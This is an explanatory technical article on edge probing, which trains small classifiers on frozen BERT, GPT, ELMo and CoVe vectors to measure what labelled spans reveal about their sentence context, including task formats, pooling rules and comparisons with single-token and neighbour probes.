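# Edge probing: measuring what a text span's vectors carry about the surrounding context in language models

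## Contextual word vectors and the probes that read them

Edge probing tests what a language model's internal representations contain about a sentence. A researcher marks one or two spans (runs of adjacent words) and takes the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model computed for those words. A small classifier then learns to predict a label from those vectors alone, such as whether a phrase names a person or a company, or whether "it" refers to "Disney". Many of these labels depend on the rest of the sentence, which the classifier never receives. If it predicts them more accurately than the marked words alone would allow, the vectors must also contain information about the surrounding words. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the technique and named it after the edges of a graph, because it splits each sentence's annotation into separate links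 between a label and one span or a pair of spans.

### Static and contextual vectors

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One of the tokenizers that Tenney and colleagues used splits "pineapples" into "pinea" and "pples". The model looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in one vector per token and outputs one revised vector per token. The smaller version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 12 layers and uses embeddings of 768 numbers.

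In BERT and most later models, information moves between tokens through attention. For each token, a layer assigns weights to the tokens available to it, computes a weighted sum of transformed versions of their vectors, and combines that sum with the token's own vector. In a left-to-right model such as GPT, only the token itself and earlier tokens are available, and *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (2024) identifies attention as the mechanism that brings in information from those earlier tokens. BERT's attention covers both earlier and later tokens.

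An embedding taken directly from the embedding table is static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every context. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) defines a contextual vector as a function of the entire input sequence. A static vector combines the different senses of an ambiguous word. In GloVe, a popular set of static vectors, the nearest neighbours of "suit" include the legal terms "lawsuit", "sued" and "complaint" as well as "jacket", according to *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations* (2020).

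The BERT versions that Tenney and colleagues probed convert all text to lower case, so in "The Met is closing soon", the museum's name becomes the same token, with the same embedding, as the past tense of "meet". Only the neighbouring words show that "met" is a noun here, since "the" needs a noun after it and "is" needs a subject. If the layers add this evidence to the vector for "met", that vector will differ from the one in "we met at noon", and a classifier could learn to tell noun from verb by the difference.

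A word's part of speech can usually be predicted without context. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports that 89% of part-of-speech tags were correctly predicted from the embeddings alone, before any layer had mixed in context. Other labels depend much more on the surrounding words. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of simple linear classifier on GloVe vectors, which ignore context, and on vectors from BERT's best layer. On one standard part-of-speech dataset, the scores were 90.5 and 97.0. On the role that a preposition plays in its sentence ("for" marks a duration in "booked for 2 nights"), they were 40.8 and 79.6. The gain over GloVe, 6.5 points in the first case and 38.8 in the second, is therefore a better measure of what context contributes than BERT's score alone.

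### Probes, frozen encoders and F1

The small classifier in these experiments is the probe, and the pretrained model under examination is the encoder. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), describes them as two functions. The encoder f turns a text x into vectors, f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps those vectors to a property z, such as a part of speech. A researcher fits g on labelled examples and scores it on others. Belinkov points out that the result depends on g and the labelled dataset as well as on f, and much of the later argument about probing is over how much each contributes.

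Probing is older than contextual vectors. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on static word embeddings to see which grammatical and semantic properties they could recover. Researchers have since taken a good probe score as a sign that the vectors are of high quality, or that the information in them is readable or extractable. Belinkov fairly complains that these terms often go undefined. The safest interpretation is only that a particular kind of probe, with a particular amount of training data, could predict the label from those vectors.

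The encoder is frozen while the probe learns, meaning its weights do not change. Engineers usually fine-tune all of GPT or BERT on each new task, but a high score would then show only that the encoder can learn the task from labels, which is not in doubt. Tenney, Das and Pavlick say they freeze BERT so that it cannot rearrange its internal vectors to suit the probe. The vectors that the probe reads therefore do not depend on the task's labels.

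Edge probing reports its results as micro-averaged F1. The probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every label in a task's label set, and plain accuracy over those decisions would flatter it badly. The part-of-speech task has 48 labels, of which one is right for any given word, so a probe that answered "no" every time would be correct in 47 decisions out of 48. F1 ignores the correct noes. Precision is the share of the probe's yes answers that are right, recall is the share of the true labels that it found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

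F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set holds 100 true labels and the probe assigns 90 labels, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 0.89, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.84, which papers usually print as 84. Micro-averaging means pooling all the decisions before computing the ratios, so common labels weigh more than rare ones.

### What a whole-sentence vector hides

In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) ask what a classifier can learn about the words outside a span from the span's vectors alone. For example, in "The lawyer questioned the judge", how much can a classifier recover about "lawyer" from the vector for "questioned"?

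Edge probing tests more indirectly what a word's vector carries about its context, by training a probe to predict a label that a person could hardly assign without the surrounding words. One of the sentences that Tenney, Das and Pavlick examine begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". The words "smoked" and "playoffs" show that "toronto" is a sports team here. If a probe receives only the vector for "toronto" and still predicts "organization", either the vector carries information from those words or the prediction is correct by chance, based on the name alone. Distinguishing the two requires a baseline, the same probe trained on vectors with no context in them.

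The best-known probes of the time could not address the question, because they worked on whole sentences. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten tasks in which a classifier had to predict a property of a sentence from a single vector for the whole sentence. The properties included the tense of the main verb and whether the subject was singular or plural. Each task had 100,000 training sentences, with equal numbers per class. In the tense and number tasks, no target word appeared in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could not simply memorise that "went" is past.

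A plain average of static word vectors did very well on tense and number, even though it involves no contextual processing. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to redundancy in ordinary prose. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb's tense was also the majority tense of the sentence. The corresponding figures were 75.9% for subject number and 78.7% for object number. A classifier can therefore predict "past" from the verbs in the sentence without identifying the main one. Even a method that used only weighted word counts reached 77.7% on tense, where guessing gives 50%.

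The problem comes from pooling, and redundant sentences only make it easier to see. To represent a sentence as one vector, an encoder must average or otherwise combine its token vectors, and the result does not record which token contributed what. Suppose a classifier learns from the average of the five vectors in "The Met is closing soon" that "Met" is a noun. The encoder may have put that information into the vector for "Met", or the embeddings of "the" and "is" may have entered the average nearly unchanged, allowing the classifier to infer it from them. The classifier's score would be the same in both cases.

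Tenney and colleagues describe this confound and mention one way around it, testing on pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. Their probe instead pools vectors only within the marked spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come through the encoder. Others had already probed single tokens in a similar way for parts of speech and word forms, as they acknowledge. Edge probing extended the approach to phrases and to relations between them, such as who did what to whom.

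### A summer workshop and four encoders

The work began in 2018 at the Frederick Jelinek Memorial Summer Workshop on Speech and Language Technologies (JSALT). In his 2019 slides, *Task-Independent Sentence Understanding Models*, Bowman recalls about twenty people spending six weeks at Johns Hopkins University. The research proposal on JSALT's *The Sentence Representation Learning Team* (2018) is mainly about building better models of sentence meaning around a single shared encoder. Its closest reference to probing is a closing phrase about "linguistically sophisticated error analysis". Bowman lists edge probing among the papers that emerged from follow-up work, along with *Looking for ELMo's Friends* (Bowman, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018), a companion study by an overlapping group on the choice of pretraining task.

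A change in encoders helps to explain the design of edge probing. Encoders had switched from producing one vector per sentence to producing one per token, so tests that accepted only sentence vectors no longer fitted the models that people wanted to understand. In *GLUE*, slides about a benchmark for language understanding, Bowman, Wang and colleagues argue that a sequence of vectors is preferable for most tasks and can always be pooled when a task needs a single vector.

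The first version of the edge probing paper covered CoVe, ELMo and GPT. The revised version for ICLR 2019, a machine learning conference, added BERT, which came out after the paper was submitted. CoVe and ELMo use LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one token at a time and carries a running state. GPT and BERT are transformers, which are built around attention.

| Encoder | Network | Training |
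|---|---|---|
| CoVe (2017) | two-layer LSTM, both directions | translating English into German |
| ELMo (2018) | two-layer LSTM, both directions, on top of character-based word vectors | predicting words from the text before and, separately, after them, mostly in newswire |
| GPT (2018) | 12-layer transformer, left to right | predicting the next token in books |
| BERT (2018) | 12- or 24-layer transformer, both directions | filling in masked tokens and judging whether one sentence follows another, in books and Wikipedia |

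All four are historical models. In his slides, Bowman called BERT "very big" at over 300 million parameters, a size that is now tiny. The scores in the early papers describe only these encoders, and applying them to a current system requires further argument or experiment.

The revision of *What do you learn from context?* also changed a conclusion. The original abstract ranked ELMo above the other encoders. Tenney and colleagues had then read GPT by joining its top layer to its embeddings. In the revision they also tried a learned weighted sum over all of GPT's layers, which raised its average F1 from 83.2 to 84.4, the same as ELMo's. This change in how they collected vectors from the same GPT model removed ELMo's lead over it.

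In a study published later in 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick applied edge probing to BERT alone, layer by layer, to estimate how deep in the network each kind of label becomes readable. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) treats the paper by Liu and colleagues, which probed single words and pairs of words with a linear classifier, as a second, simultaneous origin of the method. The design has stayed in use longer than the models it was made for. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) uses a simplified version in which the probe receives only the vector of the span's first token, whereas Tenney and colleagues pooled all the vectors in the span.

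## How an edge probe turns labelled spans into predictions

### Labelled edges

Edge probing puts every kind of annotation into one format. A sentence is a list of tokens, T = [t₀, t₁, …, tₙ], and a labelled edge is a set {s1, s2, L}, where s1 is a span, s2 is an optional second span, and L is the set of labels that hold for them. Tenney and colleagues write a span that starts at token i and ends just before token j as [i, j). In "I eat strawberry ice cream", counting from zero, "eat" is [1, 2) and "strawberry ice cream" is [2, 5). Semantic role labels describe who did what to whom, and the label A1 marks the thing acted on, so the edge is {[1, 2), [2, 5), {A1}}.

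The same verb has a second edge, {[1, 2), [0, 1), {A0}}, because "I" refers to the one who eats. jiant's *Edge Probing*, the guide to the software behind the experiments, shows an almost identical sentence stored this way, as one text with a list of targets. The roles around a verb constrain each other, but each target is labelled separately, so a probe can label both "I" and "strawberry ice cream" as A0. The advantage of this format is that tasks as different as tagging words and resolving pronouns can share one classifier design and one score.

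### Eight tasks and their data

In the table, bold marks the first span and italics the second. The last column counts the labels the probe can choose from.

| Task | Example | Correct label | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | it is a global **brand** | noun | 48 |
| Constituents | it **is a global brand** | verb phrase | 30 |
| Dependencies | **Atmosphere** is always *fun* | subject | 49 |
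| Entities | The important thing about **Disney** | organization | 18 |
| Semantic roles | I **eat** *strawberry ice cream* | A1 | 66 |
| Coreference | **Disney** is that *it* is a global brand | true | 2 |
| Proto-roles | *It* **endorsed** the White House strategy | awareness, existed after, and others | 18 or 20 |
| Relation classification | The **burst** has been caused by water hammer *pressure* | cause and effect, second to first | 19 |

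A constituent is a phrase in the grammatical tree of a sentence, and a dependency links a word to the word it grammatically depends on. The coreference task is to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Proto-roles replace a single role like A0 with a list of properties, such as whether the participant was aware of what was happening and whether it still existed afterwards. Several of these properties can hold at once, so L is a set.

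*Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* classes the first three tasks as syntactic and the other five as semantic. Semantic roles fit that division badly because, as Tenney and colleagues note, core roles such as A0 and A1 closely follow the sentence's grammar, while labels for purpose or cause depend more on meaning.

The data for five of the tasks (parts of speech, constituents, entities, roles and coreference) come from OntoNotes 5.0, a large annotated English corpus. The dependency data come from the English Web Treebank. The proto-role task has two label counts because it uses two small datasets, SPR1 and SPR2. The relation data are web sentences from a 2010 competition, SemEval Task 8, with nine relation types that can run in either direction.

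OntoNotes marks only the pairs of expressions that corefer. To get negative examples, Tenney and colleagues paired all the other marked expressions. They also added a harder coreference set in the style of the Winograd schema, where grammar alone does not determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they" could grammatically refer to either group. The Winograd set is balanced between true and false pairs.

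Part-of-speech tagging has about 2.07 million training targets and Winograd coreference has only 1,787, so a low score on Winograd coreference may partly reflect a probe with too little training data. According to jiant, which gives exact counts, several entries in the paper's table of dataset sizes are wrong. For example, OntoNotes coreference has 207,830 training targets, not the 248,000 printed in the paper.

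The guide also gives two scoring conventions needed to compare results. The coreference score is the F1 of the "true" label alone. The overall score for semantic roles excludes the labels for references (words like "who" that stand in for an argument) and continuations (the later pieces of a split argument).

### The probe receives the correct spans

An edge probe is given the spans from the human annotation and only has to label them, whereas a parser must find the phrases first. The probe doesn't have to work out that "strawberry ice cream" is a unit and "eat strawberry" is not, and a constituent probe is only given spans that are constituents. Tenney and colleagues therefore warn that their scores are generally not comparable with those of systems that find and label spans jointly. For example, the F1 of 87.0 they report for the larger BERT on constituents does not measure how well BERT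 would parse.

The format does not require the spans to be given. *Generalizing Natural Language Analysis through Span-relation Representations* (2019) uses spans and relations between them for end-to-end extraction, so it scores the same SemEval relation data with a span-based F1. Giving the probe the spans makes the task easier and is the better choice for edge probing. If the probe also had to find the spans, a wrong answer could come from a misplaced boundary or a missing label, and the score would mix the two.

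### Moving spans onto the encoder's tokens

Annotators split text by the conventions of their corpus, and every encoder has its own tokenizer. Tenney and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with "I don't like pineapples." The original annotation splits it into I / do / n't / like / pineapples / . and puts "pineapples" at [4, 5). CoVe's tokenizer cuts "n't" in two, which moves the word to [5, 6). A subword tokenizer that keeps "n't" whole but splits the fruit in two puts it at [4, 6). (The paper prints [5, 7) for this last case, which does not match its own list of subwords.)

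To convert the spans automatically, they join the encoder's tokens with spaces and align the result with the original text, byte by byte. The alignment uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. This gives a table Ã linking bytes to bytes. A second table, U, links the encoder's tokens to their bytes, and a third, V, does the same for the annotators' tokens. Multiplying them links tokens to tokens:

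A = U Ã Vᵀ

The new span runs from the first encoder token that overlaps the old span to the last, so it can include characters outside the old span. If a tokenizer splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", for example, the new span for "do" would include the "n" of "n't", and with it a hint of the negation. Such cases should be rare in English, because these tokenizers do not join words across a space, but they let in a little information from outside words, which the method depends on excluding.

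### Choosing among the layers

The frozen encoder now processes the whole sentence. An encoder with N layers produces N + 1 vectors for token i: the embedding hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ and one vector from each layer, hᵢ⁽¹⁾ to hᵢ⁽ᴺ⁾. The probe needs a single vector eᵢ for each token, and Tenney and colleagues used the same two methods to make it for BERT and GPT.

Concatenation joins the embedding to the top layer's vector:

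eᵢ = [hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ ; hᵢ⁽ᴺ⁾]

For the 12-layer BERT, this gives a vector of 1,536 numbers. Information from the layers between the bottom and the top is included only if it is still present in the top layer.

Scalar mixing, the weighted sum that erased ELMo's lead over GPT, comes from ELMo itself:

eᵢ = γ Σₗ wₗ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾, with w = softmax(a)

The softmax function exponentiates each score in a list and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Training sets the layer scores a₀ to a_N and the scale γ separately for each task. For the 12-layer BERT, this adds only 14 parameters, and the mixed vector keeps the model's usual 768 dimensions. Tenney, Das and Pavlick say they chose this design because it lets the probe draw on many layers without adding many parameters.

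Mixing worked better in most cases. On the 24-layer BERT it raised the average F1 over the suite from 84.2 to 87.3, and on constituents from 80.1 to 87.0. Tenney and colleagues attribute the gain to the middle layers, which hold more of the relevant information than the top one. (Researchers also read the learned weights as evidence of where in the network a label becomes readable, which is a separate and more disputed use.)

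Neither method combines vectors of different tokens. A layer's weight is the same at every position, so the mixed vector for "cream" is a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors for "cream" at different depths. Any information it carries about "eat" therefore comes from the encoder. Both methods also include the embedding, so the probe always has access to the word's context-free vector, however much the upper layers change it.

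### Where the rest of the sentence drops out

The probe first shrinks each vector to 256 numbers with a learned linear map:

uᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾ eᵢ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, for k = 1, 2

Here k indicates which span the token belongs to. The encoders produce vectors of 768 to 2,048 numbers, and the projection brings them to a common size. Each span has its own A and b because the probe may have to extract different information from each, such as what kinds of participant the verb "eat" takes and what kind of participant "strawberry ice cream" could be.

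Spans vary in length and the classifier needs an input of fixed size, so the next step pools the projected vectors of each span into one. Tenney and colleagues use a learned weighted average, known as self-attention pooling. The probe computes a score for each token from that token's vector alone, converts the scores in the span into weights, and adds up the vectors:

zᵢ = v⁽ᵏ⁾ · uᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾

αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ), where m runs over the tokens of the span

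r⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾, over the same tokens

Suppose the scores for "strawberry", "ice" and "cream" are 0.2, 0.1 and 1.3. Their exponentials are 1.22, 1.11 and 3.67, which sum to 6.00, so the weights are about 0.20, 0.18 and 0.61. The pooled vector therefore comes mostly from the vector for "cream", the head of the phrase. "Eat" is alone in its span, so its weight is 1 whatever its score.

The sum in the denominator of αᵢ is the exact point at which the probe loses the rest of the sentence. AllenNLP's *self_attentive_span_extractor*, the documentation for this operation in the toolkit that Tenney and colleagues used, makes the point clear. The code computes a score for every word in the document and then normalises only over the words inside the span. "I" does get a score, but it has no share in the weights and its vector does not enter the sum. From here on, anything the probe uses about "I"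 must have reached the vectors of the other four words earlier, inside the encoder. (The attention in BERT and GPT that can carry it there is a separate step from this pooling.)

Pooling also discards word order, because a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The probe receives no token positions and no distance between the two spans. With plain embeddings as input, it works from what Tenney, Das and Pavlick call a bag of word pieces, so it cannot distinguish the span "dog house" from the span "house dog". A probe on contextual vectors can, if the encoder has recorded the order. Part of what contextual vectors add may therefore be the order of words within the span, which complicates Tenney and colleagues' use of a lexical baseline to isolate the surrounding context.

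### One yes-or-no decision per label

The probe concatenates the two pooled vectors into a list of 512 numbers, or uses the single vector of 256 if the task has one span. A small two-layer network transforms the result into a vector h, and an output layer turns h into one probability per label:

h = MLP([r⁽¹⁾ ; r⁽²⁾])

p = σ(Wh + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain network of this kind. The sigmoid function σ squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1 without regard to the others. For "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" the probe outputs 66 probabilities, and training pushes the one for A1 towards 1 and the other 65 towards 0. It does this by minimising binary cross-entropy, summed here over the labels:

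loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a correct label and 0 for any other. If the probe gives A1 a probability of 0.9, that label adds 0.11 to the loss. If it also gives A0 a probability of 0.2, that adds another 0.22.

The probe applies a sigmoid to each label, so it estimates each label's probability independently. A softmax, the usual choice for semantic roles, would make the probabilities sum to 1 and so treat the labels as exclusive. That doesn't work for proto-roles, where an edge can have five correct labels or none. Tenney and colleagues also use independent estimates in every task because they can then score any label or group of labels separately, which is how they compare core roles with the rest. However, the probe may predict two incompatible roles, which F1 penalises as a false alarm, or no role at all, which it penalises as a miss.

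Tenney and colleagues start training with a learning rate of 0.0001, halve it when the validation score has not improved over five checks, and stop after twenty checks without improvement. Training takes little compute. jiant's guide estimates that a run with CoVe on the smaller proto-role set takes about four minutes on a K80, an old graphics processor.

### How much the pooling rule matters

Tenney and colleagues used the same pooling rule for every encoder they compared, while Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020) varied both the encoder and the pooling rule in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*. They tested eight encoders, the base and large sizes of BERT and three of its successors (RoBERTa, SpanBERT and XLNet), with six pooling rules on six tasks. Four of the tasks came from the edge probing suite. The other two were to predict whether a span is a constituent and whether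 it mentions an entity. For the constituent task, they paired every real constituent with a random span of the same length. For the entity task, they sampled five false spans for every true one.

Three rules use every vector in the span. Average pooling weights them equally, attention pooling is the rule described above, and max pooling takes the largest value for each of the 256 dimensions. The other three use only the first and last vectors. "Endpoint" concatenates the two, "diff-sum" concatenates their sum and their difference, and "coherent" keeps one part of each and appends a number that measures how well two other parts match.

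Toshniwal and colleagues found that, with frozen encoders, the pooling rule mattered more overall than the choice of encoder. The largest effect they report was in constituent labelling, where average pooling scored more than 10 points below the best rule. When they fine-tuned the encoders on the task, the gap shrank to less than half a point. This is probably because fine-tuning lets an encoder move information to wherever the pooling rule will pick it up.

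Coreference was less sensitive. These are the F-scores for the large versions of the four models, all frozen:

| Pooling rule | BERT | RoBERTa | SpanBERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90.6 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 89.8 |
| Attention | 92.0 | 93.0 | 92.6 | 90.9 |
| Max | 91.4 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 90.8 |
| Endpoint | 90.5 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 89.7 |
| Diff-sum | 91.1 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Coherent | 90.5 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.4 |

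On this task, the choice of pooling rule matters about as much as the choice of model. Changing the rule moves the score by 1.2 to 2.3 points for a given model, and changing the model moves it by 1.0 to 2.1 points for a given rule. Attention pooling is the best rule in every column, probably because it can pick out the head of a phrase wherever it appears. Replacing the learned layer weights with a plain average over layers lowered attention pooling's score by 0.6 points on average.

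The order changed on the constituent tasks, where rules based on the two ends of the span did best, max pooling came close, and attention and average pooling were significantly worse at labelling. This may be because many constituents have a function word at one edge that marks their type, and averaging dilutes that word in proportion to the length of the phrase. Endpoint pooling found 6.1 percentage points more of the subordinate clauses than max pooling did, and about a quarter of those clauses begin with "that". Max pooling found 15.7 points more of the inverted sentences than endpoint pooling did. The first and last words of these sentences, such as "say Mr. Dinkins's managers", make them look like ordinary verb phrases.

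Attention pooling was also erratic at detecting mentions, where it often did worse than a plain average. This is odd because it starts out as a plain average. Toshniwal and colleagues set the vector v to zero before training, which makes all the weights equal. They inspected the learned weights but could not explain why learning them had made the probe worse.

These results affect how to read the original edge probing scores, which all rely on attention pooling. The pooling rule can hardly matter for parts of speech and dependencies, where the spans are single words, and Toshniwal and colleagues found no large differences on entities, which are mostly short. On constituents, however, the published scores probably understate what a probe of the same size could get from the same vectors. It is harder to say how much this distorts the estimated contribution of context, because a better rule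 might raise the lexical baseline too, and Toshniwal and colleagues compared the rules only on contextual vectors. They also trained with a learning rate five times higher than the original and report "non-trivial gains" from that alone, so a difference of a point or two between papers may not reflect any difference between the encoders.

Pooling still affects probes on newer frozen models, although the closest recent evidence concerns whole passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling strategies on three left-to-right models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using linear probes for 17 concepts such as academic tone and toxicity. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. The best strategy averaged 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the common default of taking the last token's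 vector. Six of the concepts were so easy that every strategy scored above 0.90, which narrowed the average gap. On concepts of middling difficulty, the best strategy led the default by 0.042 to 0.113.

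## How edge probes differ from single-token probes

In the edge probing suite, part-of-speech tagging is a single-token probe, since the span is one word and the label is a property of that word. Edge probing differs from single-token probing only in its tasks on phrases and pairs of spans. A third design, the neighbour probe, takes one word's vector as input and predicts something about a different word. The table applies all three designs to "The lawyer questioned the judge".

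| Design | Vectors the probe reads | Question | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token probe | "questioned" | Is this word a past-tense verb or a participle? | The vector helps to classify its own word |
| Edge probe | "questioned" and "the lawyer" | What part does the lawyer play in the questioning? | The two spans together reveal the relation |
| Neighbour probe | "questioned" | Is the subject singular or plural? | Information about "lawyer" has reached the vector for "questioned" |

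The last entry holds only if the word "questioned" alone provides no information about the answer, so a neighbour probe needs carefully chosen sentences.

### Context in single-token tasks

A property of one word can still depend on the whole sentence, such as whether "Met" is the museum's name. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example of "love", which is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love".

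How much context can add depends on the property. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) probed for how strongly an audiobook reader stressed each word, on a three-level scale. A linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight language model, was right for 66.7% of words, compared with 62.9% for the same probe on the model's embedding layer. The gain of 3.8 points is small, but two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the labels. The text therefore only partly determines the stress, and no probe of a text model could have gained much.

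Liu and colleagues built most of their seventeen tasks on this design. In one of them, event factuality, the probe reads the vector of the event word and predicts, on a scale from −3 to 3, whether the event happened. For example, Jo stayed in "Jo didn't remember to leave" but left in "Jo didn't remember leaving". The probe's predictions correlated with the annotations at 0.50 when it read GloVe vectors and at 0.76 when it read the best layer of the larger BERT.

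Liu and colleagues used a linear probe as their standard. For each label, such a probe multiplies every number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. They chose it to find out what is easy to extract. On many tasks the linear probes came close to the best purpose-built systems of the time, and on the roles of prepositions they did better. They did worse on tasks where the label needs fine detail. On named entities, the probe on the larger BERT scored 84.4, against 91.4 for the best earlier system. On conjunct identification, the task of deciding whether a word belongs to one of the items joined by a word like "and", it scored only 47.8.

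A linear probe may score low because the vector lacks the information or because the probe is too simple to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried to tell which was true for ELMo by testing two stronger probes of nearly equal size. One was a multilayer perceptron, which still used only a single word's vector. The other put a small LSTM before the linear classifier, so it could also use information from other words' vectors.

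Performance at detecting grammatical errors depended mostly on probe capacity. The linear probe scored 29.4, the perceptron 47.5 and the LSTM 48.9, so the single vector already held nearly everything that the LSTM could use. For predicting the type of phrase three levels above a word in the grammatical tree, the scores were 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0. The perceptron helped here, and reading the other words' vectors helped further. The gap was larger for conjuncts, where the perceptron scored 55.1 and a bigger probe that read the sentence in both directions scored 87.1. Liu and colleagues conclude that ELMo's vectors do not capture what these last two tasks need. That is a little too strong for a comparison of a few probes, but the sentence's vectors together clearly offered much more than the single vector did. Edge probes must not read beyond their spans for the same reason. A probe with an LSTM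 can gather information from the context itself, so its score is weak evidence about what any particular vector carries.

### What the second span adds

Some labels depend on two expressions. In "The judge asked the lawyer to leave", the lawyer is the person asked in relation to "asked" and the person leaving in relation to "leave". A probe that receives only "the lawyer" has no information about which role to predict, whereas an edge probe also receives "asked" or "leave". Coreference depends on a pair even more clearly, because it is a relation between two expressions that refer to the same thing.

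The need for two spans is less obvious in dependency labeling. In the annotation scheme that Tenney and colleagues used, each word attaches to exactly one other word, so the label is in principle a property of the attached word in its sentence. "Love" is a subject in "love is blind" whether or not the probe also receives "blind". The second vector makes the task easier, but a probe could be trained to predict the label without it.

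Pairs are also harder to memorise than single words. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* estimates that a classifier could label 98.1% of part-of-speech test items in OntoNotes by recalling identical training items, compared with 32.1% for semantic roles and 3.4% for relation classification. Part of this difference comes from dataset size, since the relation task has only 8,000 training examples.

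### What the second span blurs

Tenney and colleagues concatenate the two span vectors and feed them to a small nonlinear classifier, so the probe can combine information from both. Suppose the vector for "lawyer" records only that this is the first noun in the sentence, and the vector for "questioned" records only that this is an active verb. The probe could learn that the first noun in a sentence with an active verb usually names the one who acts. It would then label the pair correctly, even though neither vector contains the fact that the lawyer did the questioning.

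A linear probe can do this too if its input includes a comparison. For tasks on pairs of words, Liu and colleagues gave the probe both vectors and their elementwise product:

input = [w₁ ; w₂ ; w₁ ⊙ w₂]

The score for a label is then

s = a · w₁ + b · w₂ + Σ_d c_d w₁,d w₂,d + k

where d runs over the dimensions of the vectors and a, b, c and k are learned. Without the third term, each word would add a fixed amount to the score whatever the other word was. The product lets the effect of one word depend on the other. If every c_d equals 1, the third term is the dot product, a common measure of how similar two vectors are. A probe for coreference could use it to test whether two expressions have similar vectors, even if neither vector contains any information about the other expression.

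A probe can often judge a pair of words correctly from static vectors, which carry no context. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the probe predicts whether a grammatical dependency links two words. For every true pair, they made a false one by replacing the head (the word that the other depends on) with a random word from the same sentence, so guessing would give 50%. With static GloVe vectors, the probe scored 74.1. Many of the false pairs are easy to reject from the words alone, since a word like "the" is very rarely a head. With the best layer of the larger BERT, the probe scored 89.6. The extra 15.5 points must come from BERT's vectors, but the scores don't show whether one vector identifies the other word or each holds a clue that the probe has to match.

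The choice of probe can also affect how much information about a relation contextual vectors appear to carry. On coreference, Liu and colleagues' linear probe scored 72.9 with ELMo's context-free layer and 73.2 with its mixed layers, a gain of 0.3 points. Tenney and colleagues used whole spans and a nonlinear probe on coreference data from the same corpus, and they report a gain of 8.7 points for ELMo. The two studies also chose their false pairs differently and used different measures, so the probe may not explain the entire difference. Still, Liu and colleagues' conclusion that contextual vectors capture little transferable information about coreference holds only for their setup.

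### Klafka and Ettinger's five-word sentences

A neighbour probe avoids this ambiguity because its classifier receives only one vector. Klafka and Ettinger generated sentences with a fixed pattern of determiner, subject, verb, determiner and object, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They chose one word as the target and trained a separate classifier on the vectors at each of the five positions to predict a property of that word.

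They tested six properties, three for nouns and three for verbs:

| Target | Property | Contrasting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Subject or object | Number | lawyer / lawyers |
| Subject or object | Gender | waiter / waitress |
| Subject or object | Animacy | turtle / car |
| Verb | Tense | betrayed / betrays |
| Verb | Causative alternation | melted ("the ice melted" also works) / bought ("the ice bought" does not) |
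| Verb | Dynamic or stative | found / observed |

Each task had 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences, with the two answers balanced. Klafka and Ettinger also kept the other words in each sentence from revealing the answer. When the target was the subject's number, for example, all verbs were in the past tense, because present-tense forms such as "question" and "questions" would reveal it. To check this control, they trained the same classifier on GloVe vectors, and it performed at chance on every word except the target. Any above-chance accuracy on another word's contextual vector therefore had to come from the encoder.

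The main classifier had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Smaller and larger classifiers gave similar results. Klafka and Ettinger repeated each training run 50 times and left out occasional runs that failed to learn. They probed the final layers of ELMo, GPT and the 12-layer BERT, and found the same overall patterns in the layer just below the final one.

The probe could usually recover the subject's number and animacy well from BERT's vectors for the other four words. But it recovered the subject's gender almost perfectly only from the subject noun itself. From any other word, it was right about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The object's gender was also harder to recover from other words. BERT evidently does not spread every property of a noun equally through the sentence.

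ELMo's vectors had a different pattern. The subject's gender was easy to read from the verb and both words of the object, but harder to read from the subject noun. The object's gender was harder to read throughout, and its animacy was harder to read from the two words of the subject.

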